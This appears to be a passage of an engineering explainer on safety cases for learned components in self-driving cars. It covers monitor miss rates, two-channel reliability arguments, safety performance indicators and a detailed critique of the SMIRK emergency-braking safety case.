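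Developers can also get the miss rate wrong by measuring it on the wrong cases. The *m* in the formula applies only to events in which the model fails. The model fails in 200 of the 1,000 unfamiliar events in a million hours. A monitor that misses 5% of all 1,000 events misses 50, and in the worst case all 50 are among the model's 200 failures. *m* is then 25%, and the total is 54 accidents per million hours. Developers should therefore measure the miss rate on the model's actual errors, and report it separately for errors that arise from gaps in the simulator.

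### Why two failure probabilities don't simply multiply

The same problem affects any system with two safeguards, or channels. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments which showed that developers cannot assume independence, even when separate teams write the programs.

The main reason is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. But both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the simple product suggests. This happens even though neither channel affects the other. In general, the probability that both fail is

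*p*(A) × *p*(B) + Cov(*θ*(A), *θ*(B)),

where *θ* is a channel's probability of failure on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance is positive if the same demands are hard for both. Developers rarely know the covariance. A second channel usually still helps, but they can't tell by how much from the two failure rates alone.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for some systems. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One consists of about 100,000 lines of software, with a requirement of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates.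 Assessors then estimate the probability that it is imperfect, instead of how often it fails.

The argument has four steps.

1. The system fails only if the complex channel A and the simple channel B both fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, this never happens. If B is imperfect, assume pessimistically that it fails whenever A does.
3. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
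4. Whether B is imperfect depends on how engineers built it and stays the same for every demand. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere does not make this particular demand any more likely to be a hard one for A. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

But assessors don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may have a common cause. For example, if A fails in a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for faults common to both channels, and suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value. This doubles the result to about two failures in 100,000 demands. If the figures for A and B both improved to one in 10,000,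 their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of *C*.

A version for monitored systems gives the rate of undetected failures as at most

*M* + *F* × *P*,

where *F* is the failure rate of the main system, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. Aircraft guidelines accept a similar trade. They suggest that a main channel developed to level C can reach level A, the highest, if it has a level A monitor.

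Shared mechanisms can make a good monitor ineffective, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled pumping had calculated the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both pumping computers had failed.

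Littlewood and Rushby suggest checking how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They generally advise monitoring conditions taken directly from the safety case, because a component can meet its own specification while the system is in danger. For the car, such a condition would be "no solid object within the stopping distance" rather than "the detector is at least 50% confident".

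### Can a learned monitor be possibly perfect?

A learned monitor almost certainly can't qualify as possibly perfect. A single relevant failure in testing disproves perfection, and learned monitors regularly miss cases in tests. The probability of imperfection is then 1, so the developers can't claim any credit for the monitor under the formula. Bensalem and colleagues consider a possibly perfect machine learning model unlikely in any real application, because failures are too easy to find. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that misses several per cent of dangerous cases is far from quasi-perfect too.

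Mathematical proof might help with a very small network that has only a few numerical inputs, but it is unlikely to help with image models. Paterson and colleagues report that current proof methods can't handle many of the networks that industry uses. Where the methods do work, they often prove only that small changes to particular inputs leave the output unchanged, which doesn't establish how the network would respond to a child in a box.

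A simple rule is a much better candidate. Engineers could verify a short program that brakes whenever a measured distance is less than the stopping distance. But they would be proving only that the program follows its rule, as the monitor on Flight 903 did, and not that the rule fits the danger. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this fit varies from one event to the next, so assessors have to measure it as a reliability and can't include it in the claim of perfection.

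In the car example, suppose the braking program has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and 3% of the model's dangerous outputs involve something the rule does not cover, such as black ice. Then at most about 6.2 dangerous cases per million hours go undetected, nearly all of them from the 3%. If the fallback and false alarm figures stay the same, the total is 11.1 accidents per million hours. But a car that brakes for every solid object will probably have more false alarms. At one false alarm per hour instead of 0.1, the total rises to 20.1, just above the criterion.

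Learned monitors can still be useful alongside such a rule, for instance by detecting a dirty lens. In the safety case, developers can credit them with the share of the model's errors that they catch in realistic tests. The case is stronger if the monitors use different sensors and real recordings that were not used to train the model. The monitors and the model are then less likely to fail together, but developers still have to measure how often they do.

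### Can anyone complete an argument about unknown events?

A sceptic might object that no safety case can cover events nobody has thought of. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* partly supports this objection, warning that a complete definition of the safe context "could be an intractable task" in a complex open world. The estimates of *f*, *m* and *b* have the same weakness, because developers base them on events they know about. Suppose that in a tenth of the unfamiliar events the model always fails and the monitor never detects a problem. Those events alone would cause 100 accidents per million hours.

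One reply is to narrow the system's operating limits. Anderson and Dennis note that an accident at a nuclear site may have worse consequences than one on the road, but that the nuclear environment is generally well constrained. Engineers can inspect a pond or a glovebox and control what enters it. A car company can exclude storms, unmapped roads or speeds above 30 km/h, but people will still bring unexpected objects into the street, and each restriction makes the service less useful.

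Developers can also include their doubts in the calculation. British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence, because some doubt always remains about its basic requirements. The car's developers could similarly add 5 accidents per million hours for causes they have not listed, raising the total from 14.8 to 19.8. The size of this allowance is a judgement, but a reviewer can see and challenge it.

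Doubts also add up across the argument. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining two channels, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident in one channel's figure and 90% confident in the other's, they can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures. By the same reasoning, 95% confidence in each of the six claims guarantees only 70% confidence that all six are true.

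Staged deployment replaces some of these assumptions with observations while few people are at risk. In the example, the developers expect about 20 dangerous outputs in the first 100,000 hours, and expect the monitor to miss one of them. If it actually misses half, there will be about ten misses. Suppose the developers stop the expansion after four misses in 20 cases. They would then have a 1.6% chance of stopping if the monitor is as good as they expect, and about a 0.1% chance of continuing if it misses half. A hundred cars that each drive 20 hours a day would need 50 days to drive those hours. The cars should have safety drivers during this stage, because otherwise each miss could cause an accident.

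The sceptic is right that none of this completes the argument, since the worst event may not occur in the first 100,000 hours. Developers should therefore claim only that the risk is acceptable on these streets, with this number of cars, until specified observations contradict this.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw a claim

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicles and other products, makes such observations part of the safety case. The standard covers the whole life of the product (UL, 2023), and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that it makes safety performance indicators mandatory. An indicator is a measurement from operation with a threshold attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers can no longer rely on that claim.

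The table gives possible indicators for the car, based on the example's figures for 100,000 hours.

| Claim | Expected | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are stated | 100 unfamiliar events | there are more than 130 |
| The data is adequate | errors in each condition match the test results | errors in any condition are clearly more frequent, such as twice the tested rate in rain |
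| The car detects the problem | 1 miss in 20 dangerous outputs | there are 4 or more |
| The fallback takes effect in time | every response within the time budget | any response is late |
| The fallback is safe | 1 failure in 50 correct alarms | there are 4 or more, counted over a longer period |
| False alarms add little risk | 10,000 false alarms, with harm very rare | there are more than 11,000, or any causes an injury |

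The system raises only about 19 correct alarms in 100,000 hours, so the developers would need more than 260,000 hours to collect 50. They should therefore also test the fallback with staged alarms. The indicators work only if someone notices the events, so reviewers also have to check samples of ordinary driving, as they do for the log of surprises.

Some conditions change too quickly for a count over many hours to track. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a score, recalculated during operation, that estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly. A network of linked probabilities calculates the score from evidence about the model and its data, combined with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. If the score falls too low, the car could slow down or stop during the same trip. But the score accounts only for listed conditions, so it can remain high when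 the car meets something entirely new.

Operating a system can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, its users found cases in which it correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not identified this danger, so no threshold covered it, and the discovery led them to re-examine the hazard analysis. A safety case therefore needs a way for users and investigators to report harm that none of the indicators cover.

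Withdrawing a claim has to change what the system is allowed to do. The developers should decide beforehand whether the cars will slow down, have safety drivers again or leave certain roads, and who has the authority to order it. Suppose a company updates its cars to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, and a car then enters one anyway. If the company's rule is to withdraw the freeway claim after the first repeat of a supposedly fixed failure, the whole fleet would leave the freeways until the developers had found the cause. This would prevent further incidents only if the company noticed the repeat promptly.

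## A published safety case built on synthetic data

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's requirements, data, test results and complete safety case for the learned component. A journal version followed in 2023. The Swedish research institute RISE, which hosts the code, rules out its use in real vehicles.

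SMIRK combines a detector trained on simulator images, an OOD check and a safety argument that follows AMLAS. The detector is dated, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. SMIRK is worth studying for its argument, because readers can trace each claim to published numbers and recalculate them.

### A small ODD and two opposite hazards

The team deliberately kept the ODD small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

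SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to a collision. When this falls below 4 seconds, which at 70 km/h is about 78 metres from a stationary object, the detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but also the more controllable, because the driver can still brake. They consider ghost braking potentially fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

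The team adapted most of its requirements from Lydia Gauerhof and colleagues' 2020 study of a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing. The main limits are as follows.

- Within 80 metres, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least 93% of images.
- Within 50 metres, it misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of images.
- Within 80 metres, it makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses the pedestrian at most once.

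The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS. The team checked in simulation that this figure was workable, but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate. Meeting the limits is therefore weak evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How the team made and divided the images

Scripts placed a stationary car on the road and moved one figure at a time in front of it. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable pedestrians: three men and three women in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male road worker. Each appeared in the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various speeds, angles and distances or moving along it, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. Five plain shapes crossed the road 20 times each to represent everything that is not a pedestrian.

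The team then assigned whole figures to the three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is much stricter than a random split, because the training images contain no children or road workers. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the model led the verification. But all three sets share the same road, fields, light and movements, so the test measures only how SMIRK responds to new figures.

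### An alarm that cancels the braking

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small network with about 7.5 million parameters. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. A box around only a pedestrian's legs may therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response.

When the detector reports a pedestrian, SMIRK cuts the object out of the image, stretches it to a standard shape, and uses an autoencoder to check whether it resembles the training data. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object for the rest of the encounter. The team switched the check off for objects within 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

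In SMIRK, an alarm prevents automatic braking and leaves the driver in charge, whereas in most designs it makes the car slow down or stop. The driver gets no warning, because SMIRK has no driver interface. If a real pedestrian triggers a false alarm, SMIRK does not brake. The check also cannot help when the detector misses someone, since it runs only after a detection. SMIRK would probably not brake for a child in a cardboard box, because either the detector would find no person or the autoencoder would reject the box as unfamiliar.

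An earlier version of the check used the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. The team replaced it because the shapes were too small to change the error much. The published design describes no other component that checks for darkness or fog, so SMIRK may keep operating outside its ODD.

### The road worker behind the average

The table shows the results on the verification images.

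| Measure | Detector alone | With OOD check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | at least 93% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | at most 7% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 | at most 0.1 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results |

The detector alone makes too many false detections. The OOD check solves this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejects many people. Within 80 metres, it removes 307 false detections and adds 2,762 misses, or nine added misses for each false detection removed. The ratio would be lower if the test contained more shapes, since 97% of the images show a pedestrian. In the last row, SMIRK passes the 3% limit in the results table but fails the 1% limit in the written requirement.

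Nearly all the added misses concern one figure. The next table counts missed images at all distances, out of roughly 67,500 for each person.

| Pedestrian | Missed by the detector | Missed with the OOD check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of SMIRK's misses of the boy happened at more than 80 metres, where the limits do not apply. Its 2,546 additional misses of the road worker all happened within 50 metres. If the road worker appears at that range about as often as the boy, in some 30,000 images, SMIRK misses him in 8% to 9% of them, above the 7% limit.

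Borg and colleagues calculated this rate separately for the boy, whom they considered the most difficult case, and found 0.81%. They did not publish a separate rate for the road worker. Their conclusion that SMIRK meets all requirements relies on the average of 3.2%, even though another requirement is that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

This is probably because the autoencoder learned from three people in ordinary clothes, and work clothes look different. In that case, the check met its specification by rejecting input unlike the training data. Adding road workers to the training images would probably help with road workers, but not with people in other unfamiliar clothes.

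### Tests of the whole braking system

The team also drove the simulated car towards pedestrians in 25 scenarios and towards shapes in 13, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK commanded braking for every pedestrian as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, and never braked for a shape. The road worker appears in four of the scenarios, so he was tested eight times. Even if those runs were independent, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

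SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 scenarios. In the first of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the second, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s. A collision was probably unavoidable in the second case, but a car that began braking at 7 m/s² after 0.3 seconds would have slowed to about 10 m/s. The published measurements cover only the time from the radar's report to the braking command, so they cannot show whether the radar or the brakes caused the delay.

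The choice of scenarios is weaker than the complete pair coverage reported by Borg and colleagues suggests. Six pedestrians and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can contain at most 25 of them, and the published list contains 21. In 13 of the 25 scenarios, the car started at 6 m/s (22 km/h) or less, although the ODD allows 70 km/h.

### Which claims depend on the simulator

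The argument starts from the claim that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD, then divides into two branches. The development branch follows the AMLAS stages from requirements to verification. The deployment branch contains the claims that the component still works inside the complete braking system and that the system responds acceptably to errors. Thirty-four documents, data sets and other items support the argument.

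RISE states that the safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces, and that it assumes the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

Several claims are easy to support only because SMIRK operates in the same simulator that produced its data.

| Claim | Evidence for SMIRK | What a real car would need |
|---|---|---|
| The data is relevant | Reviews of the scripts and a sample of images | Comparison with recordings from the car's own camera |
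| The labels are accurate | The simulator records where each figure is | Independent checks of labels on real images |
| The test platform represents the operational one | Both are the simulator | Paired tests in the simulator and on a track |
| The response to an anomaly is acceptable | SMIRK does not brake and the driver keeps control | Evidence that drivers notice the pedestrian and brake in time |

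The third claim is almost true by definition for SMIRK, but would probably be the hardest to support for a real car. The radar results have the same limitation. The team gave all pedestrians one standard radar signature and all shapes a single simpler one. It acknowledges that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results.

### Why missing negative examples matter for false braking

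The most important lesson that Borg and colleagues report is about negative examples, which are images or parts of images without a pedestrian. In real recordings, these include signposts, animals, bins, shadows and many other things that nobody planned. SMIRK's images contain only what a script puts there, and apart from the figures, only the clouds vary. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and only 0.23% contain a cylinder.

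A detector learns whatever is enough to separate its positive examples from its negative ones. If the negative examples are grass, asphalt, sky and cylinders, a rough upright outline with something like legs may be enough. The team saw a mild version of this problem when the detector could not distinguish people from plain shapes until they added the cylinders. A real signpost or a deer could trigger the same mistake and cause ghost braking.

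Suppose a real car encounters 20 harmless objects an hour that the radar briefly places on a collision course, such as signposts on the outside of a bend, and the camera takes 40 images of each. That makes 800 images an hour, so at the permitted rate of one false detection per 1,000 images, the detector would make 0.8 false detections an hour. If each concerned a different object and triggered the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 75 minutes.

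SMIRK did far better than this in its tests, but the OOD check only had to reject plain geometric shapes. The team chose the threshold using cylinders and tested it on spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids. Hodge and colleagues describe OOD detection as an open problem for inputs that look similar to the training data but have a different meaning, so a scarecrow, a statue or a life-size advertisement would be a much harder test. The 26 runs with shapes are also too few to establish a low rate of false braking. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a rate of 11% per encounter.

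Borg and colleagues leave open how developers should specify negative examples for simulated data. One practical answer is to take them from real roads. The developers could run SMIRK on an ordinary car with its connection to the brakes disabled, record every occasion when it would have braked, and copy the objects that wrongly triggered it into the simulator. To show with 95% confidence that ghost braking happens at most once per 100,000 km, they would need to drive 300,000 km without any ghost braking.

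### Evidence for real roads and a wider ODD

Developers need physical tests to check whether a car stops for people, because recordings of empty roads do not show this. They could use tests like those in a draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), the European car-safety rating programme. The protocol specifies articulated adult and child targets and includes a "robustness layer" that adds complexity and variation. SMIRK's results suggest that developers should also dress a target as a road worker and compare how the car brakes with the OOD check on and off.

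Even if SMIRK worked well within its present ODD, much of the danger to pedestrians would fall outside it. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that 77.7% of US pedestrian deaths in 2022 happened at night, but SMIRK's data contains only daylight scenes. The ODD also excludes parked vehicles. The team's test counts pedestrians as "occluded" when their bounding boxes touch the edge of the image, and SMIRK with the OOD check missed them in 22% of those images.

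A second pedestrian would affect the design as well as the data. SMIRK can keep rejecting an object after one alarm because its ODD guarantees only one object. With two people on the road, the software would need to track them separately, or a false alarm about one could prevent braking for the other. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, calls the dataset's single-pedestrian scenarios insufficiently representative of city junctions and crosswalks, and extends them to as many as three people crossing one behind another. The extension is still synthetic, so it addresses missing combinations but not the difference between simulated and real images.

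Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change most. The out-of-distribution (OOD) requirement also needs revision, because inputs unlike the training data include unfamiliar people as well as harmless objects, and a wider operational design domain (ODD) would contain more of both.

Later authors have mostly adopted the structure of the safety case. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, presents SMIRK as an example of combining a structured safety case with OOD monitoring. RISE's *SMILE IV* project applies the safety architecture to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. An OOD check may suit these robots better than it suits an emergency brake, because a slow robot could stop whenever its monitor raises an alarm. A false alarm about a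 person in unfamiliar clothes would then usually delay the robot rather than remove that person's protection.
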